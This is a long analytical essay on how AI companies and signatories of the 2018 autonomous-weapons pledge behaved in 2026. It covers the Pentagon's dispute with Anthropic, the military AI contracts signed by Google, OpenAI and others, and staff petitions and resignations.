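On the day the deadline expired, Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported. That order would have affected Anthropic's ordinary business customers, whereas the later formal determination covered only the department's own systems and work done for it.

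Amodei said he was concerned that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Defence officials replied that they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or rapidly deploy autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, they mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government may use AI for national security. They also feared that Anthropic might question a deployment at a critical moment, which the company denied it would do.

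If the officials were sincere about their plans, the two red lines would have restricted them little, at least for the time being, and the dispute was about who had the authority to decide. Their concern about authority is reasonable in a democracy, where elected governments are supposed to control the army. But a supplier is normally free to refuse to sell for a purpose it dislikes, and the department had accepted these limits when it signed the contract.

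Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because officials had relied on two different legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled two to one for the government on the second power, a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses that the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

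The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its contractors from using it on defence work, despite Anthropic's victory in California. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also objected. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argued that the court had widened what can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

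The appeals ruling makes red lines riskier for a company that sells its model for some military purposes and refuses others. The majority treated the maker's ability to redesign its model, together with its disagreement over proper uses, as a security risk. A company that never sells to the military avoids this problem, as Google did when it left Maven.

### The contracts other companies signed

Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI seemed at first to side with Anthropic. On the evening of 26 February its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's main red lines, against mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and wanted humans to stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions. In the same memo he said he hoped to reach his own deal with the Pentagon.

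OpenAI announced that deal the next day. Altman had told staff he would ask for a contract covering any use except those that were unlawful or "unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. The company also wanted technical limits, which meant keeping its models in the cloud rather than on the weapons themselves and having researchers with security clearances monitor how the military used them. OpenAI says its contract protects the red lines. Critics have found wide loopholes in the wording, and Fortune counts OpenAI among the companies that accepted any-lawful-use terms.

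The cloud limit is an obstacle to drones that carry the model on board and keep attacking after they lose their connection. It does much less to stop a model on a distant server from selecting targets and sending them to a drone by radio.

Google followed two months later. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that the company signed at 4 p.m. on 27 April, the same day that hundreds of its AI researchers asked Pichai to refuse such work. The deal amended an existing contract to cover classified work. The Information, a technology news site, first reported the terms. Reuters summarized them in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, but said it could not verify the report.

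| Subject | Reported term | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "Any lawful government purpose" | Yes, Google has to allow them |
| Safety settings and filters | Google must help adjust them when the government asks | Yes, on Google |
| Military decisions | Google has no right "to control or veto" lawful ones | Yes, on Google |
| Domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control | The AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" them | Apparently not on the government |

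The first three terms give the government rights or limit Google's. Only the fourth protects anything the pledge was about, and it records what both sides intend but includes no consequence if the government does otherwise. A stated intention can still guide how a court reads a contract, but the clause on vetoes leaves Google with little to enforce.

Even if the clause were binding, its meaning could be disputed, because it forbids autonomous weapons only where they lack "appropriate" human oversight and control. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it permits weapons that select and engage targets on their own if they pass a review. A weapon could therefore comply with the contract even if it is a kind that DeepMind pledged not to support.

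Google's contract differs most from OpenAI's on the second term. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, so it could in principle make its model refuse certain requests, whereas Google agreed to help change its filters. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described Google's contract as reportedly the more permissive.

A Google spokesperson defended the deal, telling the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) that the company supports government agencies in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance. The spokesperson called access to its commercial models on standard terms "a responsible approach to supporting national security", and said Google remained committed to the consensus against autonomous weaponry without appropriate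 human oversight. Google also drew a distinction between supplying its ordinary models and building special ones for the Pentagon.

That distinction would explain why the same company left the drone contest in February and signed in April. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* described the two decisions together, with Google willing to sell the military its Gemini models but not to build autonomous weapons technology. A company that follows this rule turns down projects that specify a weapon but sells general models to the people who run those projects. This rule is close to the narrow reading of the pledge. On the broad reading, the April contract is a problem for DeepMind, which builds Gemini, though DeepMind could reply that nobody has shown that the Pentagon uses Gemini in an autonomous weapon.

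On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. It added the software company Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). According to DW, the Pentagon described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, presented the agreements as a response to that company and said the department would never again depend on a single AI supplier.

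Claude had been the first model in the military's most sensitive systems, so Anthropic had more leverage than most pledge signatories will have. Even so, the Pentagon had eight other suppliers nine weeks after the refusal. They may not all have been equally good replacements. Reflection was a startup, Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and officials did not regard xAI's Grok as a full substitute for Claude. But Google and OpenAI competed directly with Anthropic to build the most capable models. If both had insisted on binding limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept some conditions or do without most of the strongest American models.

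Each of these companies had reasons not to be the first of them to refuse, and those reasons grew stronger as more companies signed. Fortune noted that Google could cite the number of companies that had already agreed and the legal and business risks of refusing after what had happened to Anthropic.

Outsiders still know little about the limits in these contracts. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Defense Department had released "no meaningful information" about contractual guardrails (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that the news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

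### Other organisations that signed

DeepMind was one of more than 160 organisations that signed at the launch. For nearly all the others, neither the Future of Life Institute nor anyone else has published an audit of what they went on to build or sell.

Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of mobile robots, has the longest record of promises. In 2014, four years before the pledge, it publicly promised not to build killer robots, but said it would keep supplying military customers for uses such as logistics and search and rescue. In 2022 it joined Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers in promising not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. Clearpath probably means what it has promised repeatedly over eight years, but these are still its own statements. Because its 2014 promise allowed for military customers, an outsider would have to know what those customers did with the robots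 to tell whether the company had kept it.

Rockwell Automation, an American maker of factory equipment, bought Clearpath in 2023. The pledge has no provision for a sale, so it is unclear whether it binds the new owner. Many of the small companies on the list will also have been sold, or have closed down.

Other signatories, such as the XPRIZE Foundation, had no weapons contract to turn down. Almost all the public evidence on whether the pledge restrains a company that a defence ministry wants to hire is about DeepMind, and most of it concerns the conduct of its parent company.

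### The treaty talks

The signatories had also asked governments for laws. When the pledge appeared, states were already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, which are not legally binding. One is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

Progress has been slow partly because the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Support for rules is nonetheless wide. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among the three against. But a General Assembly resolution cannot oblige a state to give up a weapon, and a treaty binds only the states that join it.

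The expert group in Geneva spent the three years to 2026 working on possible elements of an agreement. It now has a working definition, so countries can no longer use the lack of one as an excuse for delay. But when the convention's members considered the group's work in November 2026, they agreed only to continue talks, so Guterres's deadline will pass without a treaty.

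## Whether well-known signatories kept the 2018 pledge

No treaty is in force, so the pledge has relied only on its signatories' word. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Jeff Dean and Mustafa Suleyman, five of the best-known signatories, have since held senior posts at companies that supply AI to the Pentagon. The Future of Life Institute puts them at the top of its list of individual signatories, with the jobs they held in 2018.

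Whether the signatories kept the pledge depends mostly on what "support" means. The narrow reading covers only work directed at a weapon, while the broad reading also covers knowingly supplying those who make or use one.

| Signatory | Job in 2018 | Later post | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Head of SpaceX and Tesla | Head of SpaceX, which absorbed xAI | Unclear; broken if his companies worked on a swarm meant to choose its own targets | Broken |
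| Demis Hassabis | DeepMind co-founder | Chief executive of Google DeepMind until August 2026, then chairman | Kept, on the public evidence | Probably broken from April 2026 |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind co-founder | Chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind | Kept, on the public evidence | Probably broken from April 2026 |
| Jeff Dean | Head of Google's AI research | Google's chief scientist until August 2026 | Kept, on the public evidence | Probably broken from April 2026 until he left |
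| Mustafa Suleyman | DeepMind co-founder | Head of Microsoft's AI division from 2024 | Kept, on the public evidence | Depends on whose models Microsoft supplies |

### Elon Musk

Musk has the weakest defence of the five, because he decides what his companies build and whom they sell to. In 2017, within a year of the pledge, he had also signed the founders' public petition warning the United Nations about these weapons. Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, contrasted both signatures with SpaceX and xAI entering the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, and concluded that government money had become too tempting for Musk to stay consistent.

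That is a guess about his motives, but there is better evidence about the swarm's purpose. Tangermann quotes a line from Bloomberg's report that the interaction between people and machines "will directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems", which implies that the drones would be armed and not just used for scouting.

An armed swarm is a lethal autonomous weapon only if it picks its own targets. Because the contest's results are still unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX's design would have picked its own targets after losing contact with its operator. Entering the contest does not prove that SpaceX intended to build such a weapon, since Anthropic also applied while holding to its red line. The 2018 pledge also does not forbid applying for work, unlike the Star Wars pledge. If SpaceX was eliminated in the first round, it may have produced little more than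 a proposal and some software.

On the broad reading, Musk would have broken the pledge even without the contest. xAI had a $200 million contract for the US military to use its chatbot, Grok, and accepted terms allowing any lawful use before Anthropic's deadline. Musk could have refused the military's business, whereas an engineer at Google can say that somebody else negotiated the company's contract.

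### Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg

In Paris in February 2025, days after Google dropped its promise not to build weapons, Hassabis told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed". He said Google had a duty to help where it was uniquely suited to, such as in defending against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. He trusted the company's committees and senior staff to think through the difficult trade-offs.

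All of this fits the narrow reading, since a defence against cyberattacks is not a weapon that selects and kills people. But Hassabis gave that interview 14 months before Google signed its classified contract, so he did not explain in it how the contract fits his promise. He was running the lab that builds Gemini when Google agreed to supply Gemini for any lawful government purpose.

Hassabis had also received an alternative, a draft set of limits on military contracts that Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, sent him on 1 April 2026, almost four weeks before the signing. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, his essay about his resignation, that Hassabis told him to take the draft to two senior policy staff, who never delivered an assessment. Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate reason for this. If his account is right, Hassabis was willing to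 have the limits considered but did not make sure it happened.

Turner also accuses Hassabis of misdescribing the change in Google's principles. Hassabis said in another interview that they had not changed, because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Turner objects that Hassabis had just co-written the announcement of a version without the bans on weapons and surveillance, and that a rule to decide each case on its merits is not a principle. Hassabis is right that Google's 2018 principles included such a test, but they also included the bans, which staff had relied on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, called the outcome "a cautionary tale", given the condition on which Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google. Breaking that condition would not in itself break the pledge.

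In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) linked the change to Google's struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini's development. Hassabis therefore has less direct responsibility for what the Pentagon receives, but he still holds a senior post at the company that supplies it.

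Legg is DeepMind's chief scientist for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). Turner names him only as one of the senior signatories who stayed. Legg gets the same verdicts as Hassabis because he too kept working for the lab after April. The case for blaming him is weaker, though, because he did not co-write the post that announced the new principles, and no account shows that he had a say in the contract.

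### Jeff Dean

Dean was Google's chief scientist in 2026 and helped lead Gemini. In March he signed the court brief supporting Anthropic, and *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes him as the only Google executive who acted publicly.

Turner wanted Dean to do much more. He reasoned that Google could replace a hundred engineers but not Dean, so a credible threat by Dean to resign might stop the contract. Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean and wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules. The draft would have barred Google's AI from systems that select and engage targets without appropriate human control over each engagement. If a customer insisted on any-lawful-use terms, Google would ask for the legal memos behind each intended use and refuse the uses that failed its standards. A review body under the chief scientist would advise on contracts.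 Turner took the draft to a lunch with Dean on 17 March and proposed that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Google signed the contract six weeks later.

Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because he thinks such a threat would have won at least some binding terms. This inference is weak because Turner himself accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his draft. The Pentagon had just blacklisted one supplier for insisting on limits, and may have been unwilling to grant any to another. If so, a private threat from Dean could have left the contract unchanged unless it made Google give up the deal.

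Google announced on 5 August that Dean was leaving after 27 years. He and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific research from proposing an experiment to evaluating its results. Google took a stake in the company and will supply its computing for the first year, according to *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company* (Small, 2026).

Turner then added a note to his essay saying that Dean had kept his pledge by leaving, though he acknowledged that no public information tied the departure to the Pentagon. The founders instead said they wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. Current and former DeepMind staff told Fortune (2026) that the wave of departures came from rivals' cash offers, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, sinking morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

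Dean's reasons for leaving do not affect whether he is keeping the pledge now, because a pledge governs conduct and not motives. They are relevant to whether the pledge influenced him. If he would have founded the company anyway, his exit is no evidence that signing restrains anyone. On the broad reading, he was also in breach for the 100 days between the contract and the announcement, and leaving later did not undo that.

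Turner was probably right that Dean had leverage. Dean says Pichai tried over several meetings to keep the four of them, which a chief executive is unlikely to do for people he can easily replace. It is much less certain that Pichai would have given up a Pentagon contract to keep them, especially after the government had punished Anthropic.

### Mustafa Suleyman

Suleyman signed the pledge as a DeepMind co-founder and, like Musk, had also signed the 2017 petition (Fortune, 2018). He left Google in 2022, so he bears no responsibility for its later contracts. In 2024 he joined Microsoft to run its AI division, and in May 2026 Microsoft was among the companies that agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

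On the narrow reading, selling general models does not break the pledge. On the broad reading, Suleyman's position depends on which models Microsoft supplies to the Pentagon, since the company sells OpenAI's models and also develops its own. If the Pentagon gets only OpenAI's models, they come mainly through Microsoft's cloud business, and Suleyman's division has little involvement. If it also gets models that his division built, he is in much the same position as Hassabis was in April.

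### Turner's argument against staying

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner recalls that officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people in January 2026, and that he first set out to stop Google from selling cloud services to the agencies involved. He turned to the Pentagon's demands a few weeks later, and resigned after Google accepted them.

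He applies the broad reading to Google's contract to argue against the signatories who stayed. He says they knowingly still build AI for a military that wants autonomous weapons, under terms that leave Google unable to restrict how the AI is used. As evidence that the military wants these weapons, he points out that in 2026 the Pentagon requested more money for them than for the Marine Corps. The facts are mostly public and hardly disputed, so his critics have to challenge the broad reading itself.

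He also worries that later pledges will be less credible if signatories stay silent while their employer appears to do what the pledge forbids. Governments and companies would learn that AI researchers will not act even on their clearest commitments.

Turner asks signatories to explain, renounce or quit, which is more modest than the accusation suggests, because only quitting would mean losing their job. Someone who sincerely holds the narrow reading could satisfy him with a few paragraphs, which readers could then judge for themselves. Even this could be risky for an executive whose company had just signed with a government that punishes suppliers for their objections.

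Outsiders cannot check Turner's account of his private dealings, including the lunch with Dean and the exchanges with Hassabis and the policy staff. He acknowledges this and tells readers to weigh his descriptions accordingly. He avoided quoting private conversations without permission, so the other people's reasons are largely missing. Other parts of his account have independent support. For example, the New York Times reported on the petition to Dean, and Turner has published a generic version of his draft contract limits.

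### The case for the signatories who stayed

Selling a product without forbidding a use is not the same as supporting that use. Companies sell armies electricity, lorries and spreadsheets without listing banned purposes, and few people would say that their staff support everything those armies do. Gemini is also a general product. Under the contract, it is not intended for use in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and nobody has shown that the Pentagon has put it in one. A signatory who promised not to help build a particular kind of weapon could reasonably conclude that they had not done so.

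The comparison with lorries is flawed in one respect, because a lorry can only carry an autonomous weapon, whereas a capable model might select the targets, which is what the pledge is about. Turner adds that Google chose not to know how Gemini is used. He thinks it probably runs on servers inside a secure military data centre with no connection back to Google, though he calls this a guess. Courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and that seems a fair standard for the executives who agreed to these terms.

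Staying might also do more good than leaving. Turner quotes Hassabis making this case in *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind. Hassabis had tried to negotiate a structure that would protect safety without anyone having to trust Google, but he came to think this was unrealistic. He thought that even a board set up to guard safety would probably fail at the decisive moment, and that people would set the wrong limits if they fixed them years ahead. So he decided to earn trust inside Google and take part in decisions about safety when they arose. The argument is serious because a person who resigns influences the company only once and leaves later decisions to colleagues who care less. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest is some evidence for it, since the withdrawal followed an ethics review that somebody inside the company had to carry out.

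Turner answers that the April contract was the clearest test Gemini may ever face, and that the people involved secured no binding terms. He concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse, which outsiders cannot rule out. His point about the ethics review is stronger because it does not depend on what happened in private. Reviewers could assess the drone contest because the project came with a description. A contract for any lawful purpose covers every later use in advance, so the Pentagon need not send Google a new proposal for each military use of Gemini, and reviewers have no description to assess.

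Hassabis's stated reason is that the world has become much more dangerous, that nobody can take the victory of democratic values for granted, and that Google therefore needs to work with governments. Many people outside the AI industry would agree with him. But this is a reason to revise a promise, and Hassabis has not revised his, because he still opposes lethal autonomous weapons. His position seems to be that Google should help democracies defend themselves without building that one kind of weapon, which is coherent on the narrow reading. Turner supposes for the sake of argument that democracies would lose without autonomous weapons. Even then, he says, Google could have sold its AI for selected uses and refused the others, or signed the contract and lobbied Congress for legal safeguards. By April, however, the Pentagon was offering its suppliers only any-lawful-use terms, so refusing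 some uses probably meant losing the contract.

On the forum LessWrong, where Turner also published the essay, most of the comments praised him, but several readers thought he had expected too much. One argued that the government would never have left its access to the best models to chance, and that the people Turner lobbied did not have the power he thought they had. Another suggested that a company in Google's position does better to agree and then quietly fail to deliver. Turner replied that the contract's terms leave no room for this, and that he could not think of anyone in Google's chain of command who would push for it. He partly accepted the first reader's premise, because he expected xAI to supply the Pentagon regardless of what Google did, but he thought Google might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown some independence earlier.

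### The people who resigned

In 2026, at least four people publicly linked their resignations to their employers' military contracts. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that multiple Google employees had said they left over the April deal.

Caitlin Kalinowski, the first of the four, had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024 and resigned soon after it reached its agreement with the Pentagon. She said that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). In that statement, she objected to how OpenAI made the decision and did not rule out all military work.

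René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android phone software, went further and left the company. He describes himself as a pacifist and announced his departure in a note dated 18 May, according to TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships*. He called leaving "unavoidable" after the classified contract, according to Collins's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). He also complained that management had quietly given up its goal of becoming carbon-neutral and made such decisions without any internal debate, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*. Mayrhofer worked on phone security, not Gemini, so even the broad reading of the pledge might not have required him to leave.

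Turner left without another job. He had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and was unemployed when he published the essay.

The fourth, Sofia Liguori, resigned from DeepMind in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on AI that routes power through electrical grids, and became uneasy when she learned about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud and AI services to Israel. The day after news of the April contract, she stopped working and used up her sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to helping kill people at all, and to technology that makes wars easier to escalate. She also wrote to colleagues that she no longer expected general-purpose AI to do more good than harm.

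It is unconfirmed whether any of these four signed the pledge in 2018, though Turner discusses it as a promise that other people made. If they signed, they would be the best examples of people who made real sacrifices to keep it, on the broad reading. If they did not, they refused without having promised anything, while more famous colleagues who had promised stayed on.

### Everyone else who signed

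Most of the more than 5,000 other signatories would find the pledge hard to break, and a breach would be even harder to detect. The early entries on the list are mainly professors, in fields from robotics to machine ethics. A professor can take defence money or publish a method that a weapons maker finds useful, but few will ever be offered work writing targeting software for a weapon.

The 2018 pledge demands little of Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of its most prominent academic signatories. Turner criticises both for failing to speak out when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. He asked them for public statements at a conference in Paris that week. Turner says Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. Russell defended Anthropic's right to refuse from the stage and called the government's conduct an "extortion racket", but said it was up to Google and OpenAI whether to take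 the same stand. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee Russell chairs, had promised its members a poll on this and never held one. Turner has grounds to be disappointed about the poll, but neither man broke the pledge, because it contains no duty to speak and neither was supplying the Pentagon with a model.

Dozens of the early signatories were engineers and researchers at Google and DeepMind. On the broad reading of the pledge, the April contract tested the commitment of any who still worked on Gemini. The list does not show who did, because it gives each person's job at the time of signing. Dean, for example, still appears as the head of Google's research. The institute publishes the names and a running total but does not report what the signatories did next.

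Much of what other signatories did is not public. A signatory who joined a classified weapons project could not describe the work and would not want to mention the pledge. One who turned down a defence company's recruiter would usually leave no record either, because people rarely announce jobs they did not take. The public record therefore covers mostly famous people, whose employers make news, and people who resigned and explained why. Neither group is likely to resemble the less prominent signatories who changed jobs without telling anyone what their new employers made.

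## How staff at rival AI companies acted together in 2026

The people who resigned in 2026 left one at a time. Many more of their colleagues stayed and acted together, producing five joint texts between February and July. Three had signatories from competing companies. All five were petitions, including the one filed in court, because the signatories did not promise to withhold any of their own work.

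### "We Will Not Be Divided"

This letter appeared on 26 February, the day before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. Its signatories asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing the two uses Anthropic had refused: domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing without human oversight. In a passage that Axios quoted, they accused the Pentagon of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They added that this strategy could work only while nobody knew where the others stood.

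Suppose that Google and OpenAI would each prefer to refuse a military contract, but only if the other does too. A company that refuses alone loses the contract and may be punished, and its rival supplies the military anyway. If neither knows what the other intends, both may accept the contract out of fear. Knowing the other's intentions could be enough to change the outcome, and the signatories of the open letter meant to provide that information. They wanted "to create shared understanding and solidarity", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

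The argument fails if a company wants the contract whatever its rival does. The signatures also showed only what some employees wanted, while the Pentagon was negotiating with executives. OpenAI reached its own agreement about a day after the letter appeared. When Altman announced it, he asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Google therefore knew that its rival had obtained at least some protections, yet two months later it accepted a contract that reportedly gave it less control than OpenAI's.

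The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They verified that each signatory was a current employee, and let people hide their names from the public. About half had signed by name when Engadget counted them in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Anonymity protects signatories from retaliation and stops managers from singling them out for a bonus or a warning. But it works against the letter's purpose, because colleagues learn that somebody agrees with them but not who.

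The number of signatures more than tripled in two days. Hacker News user Imustaskforhelp recorded the OpenAI figure again in early March in *What will OpenAI employees do now who have signed notdividedorg petition*.

| Date | Google | OpenAI | Total | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February, 5:30 p.m. Pacific time | Over 160 | Over 40 | Over 200 | Axios |
| About 27 February | Almost 400 | The rest | Over 450 | Engadget |
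| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 | *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* |
| Early March | Not given | 98 | Not given | Imustaskforhelp |
| 10 March | Not given | Not given | Nearly 900 | Nolan |

TechRadar later put the total at almost a thousand signatures. Hardly anyone at OpenAI seems to have signed after the company made its deal, so most of the later signatures probably came from Google, where staff could still influence the company's decision.

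On 28 February the signatories made up only about 0.3% of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees and roughly 1% of OpenAI's, who numbered an estimated 10,000 at most. The share among people who build AI models was certainly higher at Google, because most of its staff do other work, but nobody has published the figure.

In the Hacker News thread, Imustaskforhelp asked what the OpenAI signatories would do now that their company had signed. Someone replied that it is a lot easier to sign a letter than to give up a million dollars a year, though the letter included no request that signatories do so.

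### The petition to Jeff Dean

That same week, Turner began gathering support for his petition to Dean by posting in a DeepMind discussion channel that the industry should stand with Anthropic. More than 125 people responded with a heart. Turner understood that Google discouraged organising in its large internal channels, so he approached those people privately. The New York Times initially reported more than 100 signatures, and the total later reached about 250.

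The Decoder reported that the signatories wanted Google to draw the same red lines as Anthropic. They asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed those lines. They told him they loved working at Google and wanted to be proud of their work, and did not say they would leave if he failed.

According to a footnote, many signatories opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, not only of Americans, but left the broader demand out to improve their chances. Turner later regretted that they had given it up before any negotiation began.

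Several senior Google employees privately signalled to Turner that if Dean took a firm stand with Pichai, they would too. This came closer to a promise than the petition did, but it was conditional on Dean and never made public, so it was not a refusal pledge. It is also unclear whether they meant to resign or only to object. Dean is not known to have taken such a stand, so nothing tested what they would have done.

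### The court brief for Anthropic

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had put the brief together. Eighteen of the signers worked at Google DeepMind, and Turner says he was responsible for eight of those signatures. He also approached Dean, who became the most senior person to sign.

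The signatories worked for Anthropic's competitors, but they argued as experts that its concerns were legitimate. They also warned, in words Nolan quotes, that punishing the company would harm American "industrial and scientific competitiveness". Someone could sign this without opposing military AI, as long as they thought the government should not destroy a supplier for refusing a contract.

Unlike Microsoft, Google did not file its own brief, although Turner sent Google's lawyers several memos suggesting one. He argued that if the government could blacklist Anthropic unopposed, it could threaten Google with the same treatment in any later negotiation.

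Later that month the judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked most of the government's measures. She noted that many outside briefs had described harm to the public, including a chilling effect on open discussion of AI safety. The employees were well placed to describe that effect, but theirs was only one of those briefs, and Anthropic might have won the order without it. Anthropic later lost in the Washington appeals court, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude.

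The brief may have had more effect on Google's negotiations. The New York Times reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven after staff protests in 2018. According to one former official, the Google signatures on the brief added to this concern. Some in the administration feared that Google might pull out again even if it agreed to broad use of its AI.

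This is the best evidence that any of the five texts affected a military customer, and it comes from anonymous sources. Turner believes that the brief made the Pentagon hesitate, but he relies on the same article, so his account is not independent confirmation. At most the brief delayed the deal. Google signed it two months after press reports in late February described an agreement as close, but ordinary bargaining could also have taken that long.

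The hesitation may even have worked against the employees. A customer who doubts a supplier's reliability can demand firmer guarantees instead of going elsewhere. An official worried about another Maven would want the reported clause that denies Google a veto over lawful military decisions. Nobody has reported why the clause is there, so this is only a possibility.

Google's managers also gave staff a reason to wait. Through March, senior people told Turner that leadership shared his concerns and would not accept any-lawful-use terms. He circulated a memo arguing the opposite, citing Google's many government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. As far as he could tell, he persuaded none of them. Employees who believed the reassurance had little reason to consider anything stronger than a petition.

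### The April letter to Sundar Pichai

By late April, some Google employees wanted a much broader refusal. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported that more than 560 had signed a letter asking Pichai to reject classified work entirely, including more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers. The count later passed 600, according to Fortune (2026).

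The April signatories asked Google to stay off classified networks altogether. Their reason was that these networks have no connection to the public internet, so the military could use Gemini there for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance without anyone at Google finding out. In February, employees had asked for bans on two uses, but a ban is of little value if the supplier cannot see how the customer uses the product. Staying off classified networks would also have ruled out harmless work, such as translation. Turner thought this was the wrong place to draw the line, but he signed because it was better than having no line.

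The letter asked Pichai to refuse the work. Reports of it don't mention the signatories threatening to refuse any work themselves. Google signed its classified contract the same day. Turner says the company never announced the deal internally and that he heard about it from a group chat late that night.

The April letter had about a fifth as many signatures as the successful 2018 protest against Maven, and this may have made it easier to ignore. Google's position had also changed. In 2018 it could leave a military project without the government threatening the rest of its business, but by April 2026 it had seen the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic.

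### How an employer can split a group

Turner had expected petitions to fail and put his hopes in people Google could not easily replace. He first thought he might need ten of them, then settled on Dean alone.

Turner avoided a larger group because he thought Pichai could break it up. In the scenario he imagined, several senior researchers say they will quit if Google signs. Pichai then offers the most senior ones a retention bonus of $15 million. If a few accept, the rest lose confidence. None of them knows how committed the others are, and none thinks that leaving alone would change anything, so they all stay.

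The risk of a joint threat to quit grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose five researchers agree to leave together, the threat works only if all five hold firm, and each has an 80% chance of turning down a bonus to stay. The chance that all five hold firm is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Each can work out that the chance of the other four holding firm is only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so anyone who quits will more likely than not give up the job for nothing. A single researcher who is equally determined, and important enough to make the threat alone, has an 80% chance of holding firm.

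The weakness of Turner's plan is that it ends if the chosen person declines, and retaining one person costs a company less than retaining five. Turner thought Dean was a good choice because he was already rich and any technology company would want to hire him, so a bonus would do little to keep him. But Dean did not take up Turner's proposal to lead a review of military contracts, and Turner had no other candidate with comparable influence over Pichai.

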